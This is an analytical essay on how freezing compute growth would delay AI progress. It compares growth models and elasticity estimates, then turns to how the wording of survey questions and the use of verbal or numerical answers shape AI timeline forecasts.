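The same slope gives an estimate of past algorithmic progress. A seven-month doubling is growth of about 3.3-fold a year. If h is 0.454, that requires effective compute to grow roughly 14-fold a year. Physical compute grew about fourfold, so better methods must have supplied the remaining factor of about 3.5. The paper's estimate is the same, but its 95 per cent interval is wide, from about twofold to 37-fold a year.

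### Projected delays and what they leave out

Compute growth may well slow without any treaty. Epoch AI points to longer lead times, because developers who once only had to rent a modest number of chips now have to build data centres and wait for chipmakers to expand their factories. Under OpenAI's spending projection, Whitfill and colleagues find that AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50 per cent success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent success, it comes seven years later than the old trend suggests.

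The delay grows with the difficulty of the milestone, because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow years. For example, if the rate of horizon growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone that the old trend puts at the start of 2029 slips by one year, and one that it puts at the start of 2033 slips by five. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen results is real, the delays get longer, and the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven.

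The second equation has no term for researchers, human or AI. The paper acknowledges that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without more chips. Its forecasts therefore hold only while experiments remain the main limit on research.

An appendix adds human staff to the model, whose number at OpenAI has grown about 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then cuts horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. By the same arithmetic, stopping compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 90 per cent, and the horizon would eventually take nearly six years to double instead of seven months.

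"Eventually" matters here because the top and bottom of the fraction take time to balance. This takes months when compute is growing fast, but much longer after a freeze. Suppose β is 0.5 and algorithms improve 3.5-fold in the year before a freeze. With experiment compute fixed and no contribution from staff, the second equation gives a fivefold improvement in the first two years and about 53-fold after ten. At the old pace, algorithms would have improved about 280,000-fold in ten years. They keep improving under the freeze, but by a smaller percentage each year.

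### Stopping compute in 2027 or 2029

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* includes labour. Research effort depends on experiment compute, coding work by people and AI, and research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. More effort improves software, and better software makes AI better at coding and research. The model's settings also allow growth in compute and staff to slow over time.

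In an online discussion of Senator Sanders's proposed moratorium, one of the model's developers ran it with Kokotajlo's settings, holding both training and experiment compute constant.

| When compute stops growing | Automated coder arrives | Time from then to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |

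Superintelligence here means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. If compute is frozen in 2027, the automated coder takes 12 years to arrive instead of three, so progress runs at a quarter of its normal speed. If compute is frozen in 2029, the remaining time grows from 1.2 years to 2.2.

The developer had also worked out the slowdown by hand before running the model. Interviews and surveys suggested that ten times more experiment compute yields about 2.5 times more research effort. Experiment compute was growing about threefold a year, and the team expected that to fall to twofold by 2030. Threefold growth is 0.48 orders of magnitude, so it raises effort by a factor of 2.5^0.48, or about 1.55, a year. Twofold growth is 0.30 orders of magnitude, so it raises effort by a factor of 2.5^0.30, or about 1.3.

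For labour, the developer assumed that 100 times more people would yield about three times more effort. Staff numbers were growing about twofold a year, slowing to 1.5-fold, which raises effort by a factor of 1.1 to 1.2. Taking 1.4 as a middle figure for compute and 1.15 for labour, compute's share of the growth in effort is

log 1.4 / (log 1.4 + log 1.15) = 0.71

or about 70 per cent. A freeze therefore leaves 30 per cent of the growth in research effort.

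Software progress falls towards 30 per cent of its old pace only gradually. The developer estimated that it would average about half its old speed over the first 12 years, based on a rough chart drawn by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and warned that the chart might be wrong. The estimate looks reasonable, because the second equation from Whitfill and colleagues, with the same invented β of 0.5, gives an average of 45 per cent over those 12 years. Software progress runs at 58 per cent of its old speed after two years, 41 per cent after five and 32 per cent after twelve.

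If compute and software normally contribute about equally to progress, a freeze removes the half that comes directly from compute and, on average, half of the rest. That leaves a quarter of the normal speed, so three years of normal progress would take 12 years, which gives 2039.

### Why two years make so much difference

A freeze that starts in 2029 allows two more years of compute growth. It also starts so soon before the automated coder milestone that software progress has little time to slow. Most of the chips lost to the freeze would have arrived after the milestone.

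The hand calculation doesn't fully explain the second run. If compute were still supplying half of all progress in 2029, losing it would stretch 1.2 years to 2.4, even if software kept its full speed. The model gives 2.2 years, so software must be supplying more than half of the progress by then, probably because compute growth is slowing in the model and AI is already helping with research.

Another participant in the discussion had guessed, without a model, that progress would run at about a quarter of its speed without more hardware, because about half of algorithmic progress, perhaps a bit more, depended on growing hardware. This matches the run with a 2027 freeze, but the run with a 2029 freeze shows a slowdown of less than half. A third participant guessed that ending chip production worldwide would make timelines only 1.3 to 3 times as long.

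The figure of 2.5 has a large effect on the result and comes mostly from researchers' opinions. In earlier interviews for AI 2027, which Davidson and Houlden report in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), researchers expected to progress 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the compute, which implies a factor of about 1.7. Using 1.7 in the hand calculation lowers compute's share of effort growth from 70 to about 60 per cent.

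The run also fixes experiment compute, though a company facing a freeze could move chips from serving customers to experiments. Doubling experiment compute this way would raise research effort by about 30 per cent, roughly what a year of ordinary growth would add by 2030. The company could do this only once or twice before it ran out of chips to move. The model also doesn't let researchers switch to work that needs fewer experiments, as DeepSeek did in part. Both responses would make the freeze less severe than it is in the run.

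AI help with research could reduce the effect of a compute freeze by making labour a bigger source of progress. It could also increase the effect, because faster coding leaves a project short of compute for its experiments. In the model, coding labour alone can never raise research effort more than 15-fold. The developer guessed that the two effects would roughly cancel.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures model and uses only eight in its own. It objects in particular to the parameter for whether each doubling of the time horizon comes faster than the last. Changing that parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, a range of 21 years, while the 2027 freeze delays it by nine. The delay from the freeze could also be quite different under another setting of that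 parameter.

The baseline has also changed, with Kokotajlo's median at mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's early 2026 update. A freeze at the start of 2027 would now come a year and a half before the milestone instead of three years, and a freeze at the start of 2029 would come too late to delay it. The dates 2039 and March 2031 therefore no longer follow from his current view, but the reasons for the difference between them still apply.

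### Constant compute and accelerating progress

Davidson and Houlden, who work at the research organisation Forethought, start their model at a later point. AI has already replaced every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. From then on, the company's compute stays constant. Software improves according to nearly the same law as in the paper by Whitfill and colleagues, but with research effort R in place of experiment compute:

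dS/dt ∝ S^(1−β) × R^λ

R ∝ L^α × C^(1−α)

L ∝ S

S is the level of software, L is research labour and C is experiment compute. The exponent λ is less than 1 because researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. The important line is the third, where labour grows in proportion to software because better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers.

With C constant, the percentage growth rate of software is proportional to S^(αλ−β). If αλ is larger than β, each improvement adds more to research effort than the next one requires, and progress accelerates. Davidson and Houlden use r for the ratio αλ/β, so the condition for acceleration is r > 1.

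Their middle values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 1.2 for r, which imply a β of 0.25. Each doubling of software then takes about 3 per cent less time than the one before, so after twenty doublings the next takes half as long as the first. If r were 0.8, each doubling would take about 5 per cent longer than the one before, and after twenty doublings the next would take 2.8 times as long as the first. In the full model r also falls as software approaches its physical limits, so even a run that starts with r above 1 eventually slows down.

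The result also depends on how much software progress speeds up when so many AI researchers first arrive. In the middle case it becomes about eight times faster, with a range from two to 32. Software that had been doubling every three months would then double every 11 days. Davidson and Houlden find about a 60 per cent chance that software alone would deliver more than three years' worth of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years' worth, measured at the recent pace, which includes growth in chips. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

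The estimate of r already includes two deductions for constant compute. Davidson and Houlden begin with evidence from image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research input. They raise r to about 4 to account for more capable models and for training after the main run. They then lower it to 3 because the number of experiments no longer grows, and to 1.7 because researchers can no longer look for methods that work only on larger hardware. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to account for ideas becoming harder to find by 2030. Without the two deductions for constant compute, this last adjustment would leave r at about 2.8.

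The reduction from 3 to 1.7 comes from using the AlexNet study's 16-month halving time for the compute needed, instead of nine months. Newer evidence supports a cut of about that size. Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods save more compute in larger runs, so progress looks slower when run size is fixed. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, fixing training runs at 10^18 FLOP roughly halves the measured speed of algorithmic progress, and the switch to transformers accounts for nearly all of what remains. Unless AI researchers find something comparable to the transformer, r could be well below 1.2, and progress would then slow down instead of accelerating.

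The different starting points explain part of the conflict with the AI Futures freeze. In 2027 most research labour is still human, and it can't double every time software does. A freeze that year could therefore delay the automation of research for years, and progress could still accelerate once AI had taken over the work. But that acceleration also depends on whether more labour keeps helping when the number of chips is fixed.

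### Can AI workers replace experiments?

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will use about σ per cent more compute for each researcher. An elasticity above 1 makes the two inputs substitutes, and one below 1 makes them complements. A common formula for research effort from compute K and labour L, with σ constant, is

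R = (wK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−w)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where w is the weight on compute. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes R = K^w × L^(1−w), which is the version Davidson and Houlden use.

Suppose w is 0.5, compute stays at 1 and AI multiplies labour. The table shows how much research effort the company gets.

| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
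| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is 0.5, unlimited labour can at most double research effort, because there are too few experiments for it to use. If σ is 1, every hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort tenfold. Whitfill and colleagues leave labour out of their main model, the AI Futures model limits the gain from coding labour to 15-fold, and Davidson and Houlden set no limit on what labour can add to research effort. The three get such different results when they restrict compute because they treat labour differently.

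The limit rises quickly as σ approaches 1, from about fivefold at 0.7 to 16-fold at 0.8 and 512-fold at 0.9. So an elasticity a little below 1 would prevent endless acceleration but still allow a very large burst of progress first.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how compute per employee changed as renting chips became cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

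A second version assumes that researchers need near-frontier experiments, meaning tests about as large as the biggest training runs. The estimated elasticity then falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

An invented example shows how the same records can support both answers. Suppose chips become ten times cheaper relative to wages, and companies respond by using 300 times as much compute per researcher. That implies an elasticity of about 2.5. But if the largest training runs grow 1,000-fold over the same period, a near-frontier experiment becomes 100 times more expensive relative to wages, and each researcher can run only 30% as many. That drop is small compared with the price increase, so the implied elasticity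 is about 0.26.

The estimates rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. As they point out, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. In a robustness check for another paper three months later, Whitfill and colleagues assumed that training takes a tenth of the two combined, which would make research compute nine times training compute. The size of the ratio wouldn't matter if it had been constant, but nobody has shown that it was.

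### Arguments about the elasticity

The past decade is evidence against a low elasticity of substitution between research staff and compute as such. Compute has grown much faster than research staff, yet companies keep paying for more of both. If the two were strong complements, companies would by now have more chips than their staff could use, and chips would take up a shrinking share of their budgets.

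This objection does not defeat the version with near-frontier experiments. Training runs have grown about as fast as research compute, or faster, so the number of such experiments a company can run has probably changed little. The company has to buy many more chips just to keep that number constant.

Critics of this version imagine a company with OpenAI's chips but staff who think ten times more slowly. If experiments and labour are strong complements and roughly balanced at the real OpenAI, the slow company already has more chips than it can use, and extra ones would not help. This seems implausible, since its staff could at least set up automatic searches or run every test at a larger scale. The objection is weaker if experiments and labour are only mild complements. With σ at 0.8 and the two inputs balanced at the real company, doubling the slow company's compute would still raise its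 research effort by about 27 per cent.

Important experiments also may not have to be near the frontier in scale. By one estimate, researchers first found the transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention in tests about ten million times smaller than today's largest training runs. Small tests can be enough if researchers extrapolate well from them. Whitfill and Wu represent this extrapolation with a constant, which doesn't affect their conclusion as long as AI is no better than people at extrapolating. If AI became better, the same chips would provide more useful experiments every year.

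The AI Futures model represents this kind of improvement as research taste. Better taste can produce accelerating progress in the model even without extra compute or coding, which the developers call a "taste-only singularity". With Lifland's settings, this has a 38 per cent chance of happening. So the model allows acceleration on a fixed number of chips, even though it limits the gains from coding labour. The result depends on whether taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, and the forecasters' estimates of taste are largely guesses.

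A newer model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), concerns a shortage of human labor. It divides research into many complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. Better technology gets more AI research work from each chip and, separately, reduces the share of tasks that need people. If AI became a thousand times cheaper to run but humans still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could become at most about ten times faster. Davidson and Houlden avoid this limit by starting after AI has taken over every research task.

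The 2026 model leaves out experiment compute, though the paper acknowledges that a shortage of it could hold back AI progress. To model a chip freeze, a forecaster would have to add an equation for experiments, which would require a value for σ.

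## How to read a quick answer and a numerical one

Few people have a growth model or a value for σ ready when someone asks them what would happen to AI timelines if compute stopped growing. They say "much later" or name a year. Naming a year may take no more thought than saying "much later", even though it looks more considered.

How long someone thought about an answer and whether they gave it in words or numbers are separate matters:

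| | In words | In numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | "AGI would come much later" | "2045", typed into a survey form |
| Considered | An argument about which kinds of research would stall | A date from a growth model |

The AI Impacts surveys mostly collect quick numbers. The introduction to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) says the survey takes around 15 minutes and asks for "current best guesses". A note above the questions on halving an input says that approximate answers are fine. Those questions are one of seven groups and ask for five percentages, so a respondent who spent equal time on each group had about 25 seconds per percentage. An answer of "30 per cent less progress" is therefore a first impression in numerical form. Haste may also help explain the surprising number of 0s and 100s.

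### How far wording moves a date

Quick numbers can change a lot with the wording of a question. In 2023, AI Impacts gave a random half of its respondents three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 per cent) and asked how many years it would be until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) became that likely. It gave the other half three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and asked for the probabilities. Grace and colleagues report that the 50 per cent point for HLMI was 17 years away (about 2040) for people who supplied years and 34 years away (about 2057) for people who supplied probabilities.

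The survey's headline date of 2047 combines the two halves with equal weight, and Grace and colleagues write that they don't know which wording gives more accurate answers. The gap between the halves is larger than many of the effects forecasters want to measure. For example, a permanent 30 per cent slowdown moved the date from 2047 to 2057 in the earlier calculation. A forecaster who asked for years in the ordinary case and for probabilities in the frozen one could find a 17-year delay even if every respondent thought the freeze would change nothing.

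Asking about every occupation instead of every task made an even bigger difference, moving the date from 2047 to 2116. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

Grace and colleagues can't explain the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, but they offer several possibilities. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. They may also have estimated when AI would be adopted instead of when it would be feasible, despite the instructions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, which is a kind of "all else equal" clause. But it seems unlikely that they expected enough disruption to account for 69 years.

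They also suggest that respondents may have given a later date for the automation of all occupations because they had first considered particular jobs. Respondents had already estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then did the same for a job they expected to be among the last. Thinking through these cases may have reminded them of real obstacles or only made obstacles more vivid. In one sense 2116 is the more considered date, but nobody knows whether it is the better one, which should worry anyone who recommends careful thought.

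Two forecasts can change by a similar proportion even when their dates move by very different amounts. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier. But the wait for tasks fell from 37 years to 24 and the wait for occupations fell from 142 to 93, so both became about 35 per cent shorter. This is some reason to ask people for a year and also for how many times longer a freeze would make the wait. The pattern doesn't always hold, since from 2016 to 2022 the date for tasks moved one year earlier while the date for occupations moved 28 years later.

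Estimates of small probabilities are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Karger and colleagues that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between two versions of a question. The median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages, and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing example odds for rare events. Either the format or the examples could have caused the change. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be harder to sway, but survey designers should still be wary of sample answers.

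### What words leave out

Giving up numbers would only make the instability harder to see. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a misunderstanding before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately thought the plan had about a 30 per cent chance of toppling Fidel Castro, but in their written report they gave it "a fair chance of success". President Kennedy took this to mean the odds were good.

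Organisations try to prevent this by defining their words, but the definitions differ. One American intelligence scale divides probabilities into seven equal bands and puts "likely" at roughly 57 to 71 per cent, while another gives it a wider band that starts at about 55. Definitions also vary within the AI Impacts surveys, where "likely" meant 61 to 80 per cent in a question about whether AI could rapidly speed up technological progress, and 60 to 90 per cent in a 2023 question about whether AI systems will be able to explain their decisions. A probability of 85 per cent would therefore be "quite likely" in the first question and "likely" in the second.

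Words about confidence are ambiguous, because they can describe either a probability or the grounds for it. Most people are highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, meaning that they have good grounds for that probability. Someone who says "I'm not confident that a freeze would delay AGI by ten years" may expect a shorter delay, or may not have looked into it.

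### What numbers add

Friedman and colleagues also provide the best evidence that forecasts lose information when they are expressed in words instead of numbers. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics, from tournaments held between 2011 and 2015. They replaced each probability with the midpoint of the band that a verbal expression would cover, then recalculated the Brier scores. With three bands, for low, moderate and high confidence, a forecast of 95 per cent becomes 83.3 per cent. If the event happens, the score worsens from 0.0025 to about 0.028.

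The table shows how much worse the scores became on average.

| Forecasters | Seven bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| All forecasters | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters' percentage losses look large partly because their scores were often close to zero, so a small absolute change is a large percentage. Their median loss with seven bands was 10.2 per cent. Most other people lose very little by using seven well-defined words. For the most extreme forecasts in the whole group, rounding slightly improved the typical result, presumably because it pulled overconfident answers back from 0 and 100. The average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability, far fewer than the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100.

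Small rounding errors can compound when a forecaster multiplies estimates. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, notes that rounding a risk of 12 per cent down to 10 makes everything calculated from it a sixth too low. If five factors multiplied together all had that error, the result would be 60 per cent too low. Errors in different directions partly cancel, but there's no reason to introduce them. Lewis recommends giving the precise number and saying separately how firm it is.

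This evidence may not apply to AI timelines. Tournament participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and Friedman and colleagues say that their data can't show how much precision helps in forecasts several years ahead. The organisers also wrote every question so that judges could record the outcome. A counterfactual question has no outcome to record, so nobody can show that "30 per cent less progress" is a more accurate answer than "somewhat less". Barbara Mellers, one of the paper's authors, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision can be real, even though her results favour numbers in geopolitical forecasting.

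Precision adds little when an estimate is unstable. Suppose a forecaster's probability typically varies by 10 percentage points from one day to the next. Rounding it to the nearest ten adds an error of about 3 points, but because the squares of independent errors add, the total error rises only from 10 points to about 10.4. Similarly, when a change of wording can move a date by 17 years, "2047" is hardly more informative than "the late 2040s". A forecaster can still use the exact figure in calculations without expecting anyone to trust its last digit.

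Numbers can also expose mistakes, an advantage that doesn't depend on their accuracy. In 2023, AI Impacts excluded 555 answers from 206 people whose probabilities fell as the dates got later. No one would have noticed the mistake if the same people had written "probably not soon".

### Whether longer thought helps

There is good evidence that people can learn to forecast better, but much less that taking longer improves their forecasts. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on a training module used in a four-year series of forecasting tournaments. The module took less than an hour and covered topics such as base rates and how to extrapolate trends. People who took it had Brier scores 6 to 11 per cent better than those of a control group, and practice also helped. This supports teaching people how to think about a forecast, but it doesn't show that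 the untrained group would have caught up by spending another hour on each question.

Working with others may also help. In the data Friedman and colleagues used, trained people in teams had an average score of 0.136, compared with 0.189 for untrained people working alone (lower is better). Some of that difference must come from the training, and team members could share information as well as spend more time thinking.

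The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament involved far more deliberation than any survey, in a process that Hadshar describes as having four stages. The tournament's superforecasters still underestimated the cost of 2024's largest training run. The deliberation may still have helped, since quick guesses might have been even less accurate. But deliberation can't replace missing evidence, such as a measurement of compute's effect on the speed of research.

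### Turning "much slower" into a date

A quick verbal answer such as "much later" can be informative, even though it doesn't give the length of the delay. Someone who immediately says that a freeze would make AGI come much later is counting on more chips, whether or not she can name a year. She may also be able to say at once whether she would expect more delay from losing half the world's AI chips or half its AI researchers. Someone else may have always thought of compute as the main driver of progress, but be surprised to find that she expects a freeze to matter little. She then knows which belief to examine.

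Suppose a freeze starts at the beginning of 2028, and she would otherwise expect human-level AI at the beginning of 2036, so eight years of ordinary progress remain. When asked, she says "much slower" could mean anything from 10 to 60 per cent of the ordinary speed. The wait is the remaining years divided by that speed. The table also shows the dates if four or sixteen years of ordinary progress remain.

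| Speed under the freeze | 4 years remain | 8 years remain | 16 years remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2034 | 2041 | 2054 |
| 25% | 2044 | 2060 | 2092 |
| 10% | 2068 | 2108 | 2188 |

Even if she is certain about the eight years, "much slower" covers dates from 2041 to 2108. Two people could use the phrase, believe they agree, and be 67 years apart. The range grows to 154 years if we include the uncertainty about the ordinary date.

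A given change in speed also moves the date more when the speed is low, because halving the speed doubles the wait. If the wait would be eight years at ordinary speed, slowing from 60 to 50 per cent of that speed adds less than three years, while slowing from 20 to 10 per cent adds forty. Averages can therefore mislead. The average of 10 and 60 per cent is 35 per cent, which gives a date of 2050, but the average of the dates for 10 and 60 per cent is about 2074. Medians avoid this problem because the middle speed always gives the middle date.

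Breaking the phrase into parts narrows the range somewhat. Suppose she thinks compute and algorithms contribute equally to ordinary progress, and that under a freeze algorithms would improve at 30 to 80 per cent of their old pace. Overall progress would then run at 15 to 40 per cent of its ordinary speed, and human-level AI would arrive between 2048 and 2081. That range is half as wide as before, but it still spans 33 years, almost entirely because she doesn't know how much algorithmic progress depends on compute.

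### Correcting other people's numbers

Forecasters sometimes adjust survey answers that they think people haven't reasoned through. The AI Futures Project had survey answers suggesting that AI was making AI progress 1.2 times as fast, but the figure on its website was 1.05. When a critic asked about the difference in an online discussion, one of the project's forecasters said the group had probably estimated its figure mostly independently and used the survey as a rough check.

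The forecaster thought respondents had not allowed enough for the difference between faster work and faster progress. A researcher who writes code more quickly still has the same number of chips for experiments, so progress speeds up less than coding does. The group also gave weight to its own views because it had thought about the question longer, though the forecaster accepted that respondents had the advantage of doing frontier research. The group would have corrected the answers less if respondents had written out their reasoning and the group had counted only respondents who showed they understood the distinction.

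The critic asked whether a better question could have made the correction unnecessary, or whether the group could have chosen the correction before seeing the answers. Cutting the gain from 20 per cent to 5 removes three quarters of it, and the critic would have guessed a cut of no more than half. The forecaster replied that speed-ups multiply, so the right comparison is how many 5 per cent speed-ups combine to make one of 20 per cent, which is about 3.7. The critic answered that this makes sense if respondents hadn't already corrected for the difference between work and progress, but less if they had. The critic mostly deferred to the group's experience.

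The group later assumed that 100 times more labour yields three times more research effort, which allows a rough check. On that assumption, 1.2 times more labour yields about 1.04 times more effort, so 1.05 is reasonable if respondents reported how much faster they worked. If they had already converted this into overall progress, the correction counts the same effect twice and 1.2 is the right figure. The survey answers alone don't show which way respondents read the question.

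A forecaster who corrects answers after seeing them can also replace the respondents' opinions with her own. Publishing both the original and corrected figures would let readers judge the correction, and announcing its direction before seeing the answers would be better still. The AI Futures forecaster did this for future surveys, predicting that people outside frontier AI companies would report larger speed-ups because their work generally depends less on compute.

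Survey designers can avoid some of these problems by finding out what respondents think they are answering. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the team asks test respondents to talk through what the questions mean as they take the survey. The 2022 form also has optional boxes where respondents can explain how they interpreted a question and which considerations mattered. Making those boxes compulsory for the questions about halving inputs would take respondents a minute or two and probably catch many of the backward answers.

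### From a quick answer to a second one

One person can use the same approach on her own forecast. The steps below continue the example of the forecaster who expects human-level AI in 2036 and considers a freeze that starts in 2028.

1. **Write down a quick answer before doing any analysis.** She writes 2036 without the freeze and 2045 with it. She asks for a year with a 50 per cent chance both times, so that a change of wording can't create a delay.
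2. **State what the clause means.** She decides that a treaty causes the freeze, that the number of chips stays fixed, and that algorithms may respond.
3. **Break the answer into parts.** She again splits ordinary progress evenly between compute and algorithms, and expects algorithms to improve at half their old pace under the freeze.
4. **Calculate a second number.** Progress runs at a quarter of its ordinary speed, the same figure as the quick guess that agreed with one of the growth-model runs. Eight years of progress then take 32, which gives 2060.
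5. **Explain the gap.** She changes one part at a time to see what would bring 2060 back to 2045. If algorithms kept their old pace, progress would run at half speed and the date would be 2044.

Her quick answer therefore probably assumed that the freeze wouldn't affect algorithms, although under her stated reading it may. That is a reason to prefer the calculated date of 2060, but she shouldn't automatically accept it, because a quick answer can reflect something that the breakdown left out. She then realises she had ignored that companies would move chips from serving customers to running experiments. She raises the pace of algorithmic progress from 50 to 70 per cent, so overall progress runs at 35 per cent of its ordinary speed and the date becomes 2050.

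She may also move her answer towards other people's, as Kokotajlo did when he lowered his estimate from 99 per cent to 90. If part of the gap remains unexplained, she should report both dates instead of dropping one. She can also follow Lewis by saying how firm the final number is. She might say 2050, for instance, and add that a good experiment on how strongly compute speeds up research would probably move that date by ten years or more.
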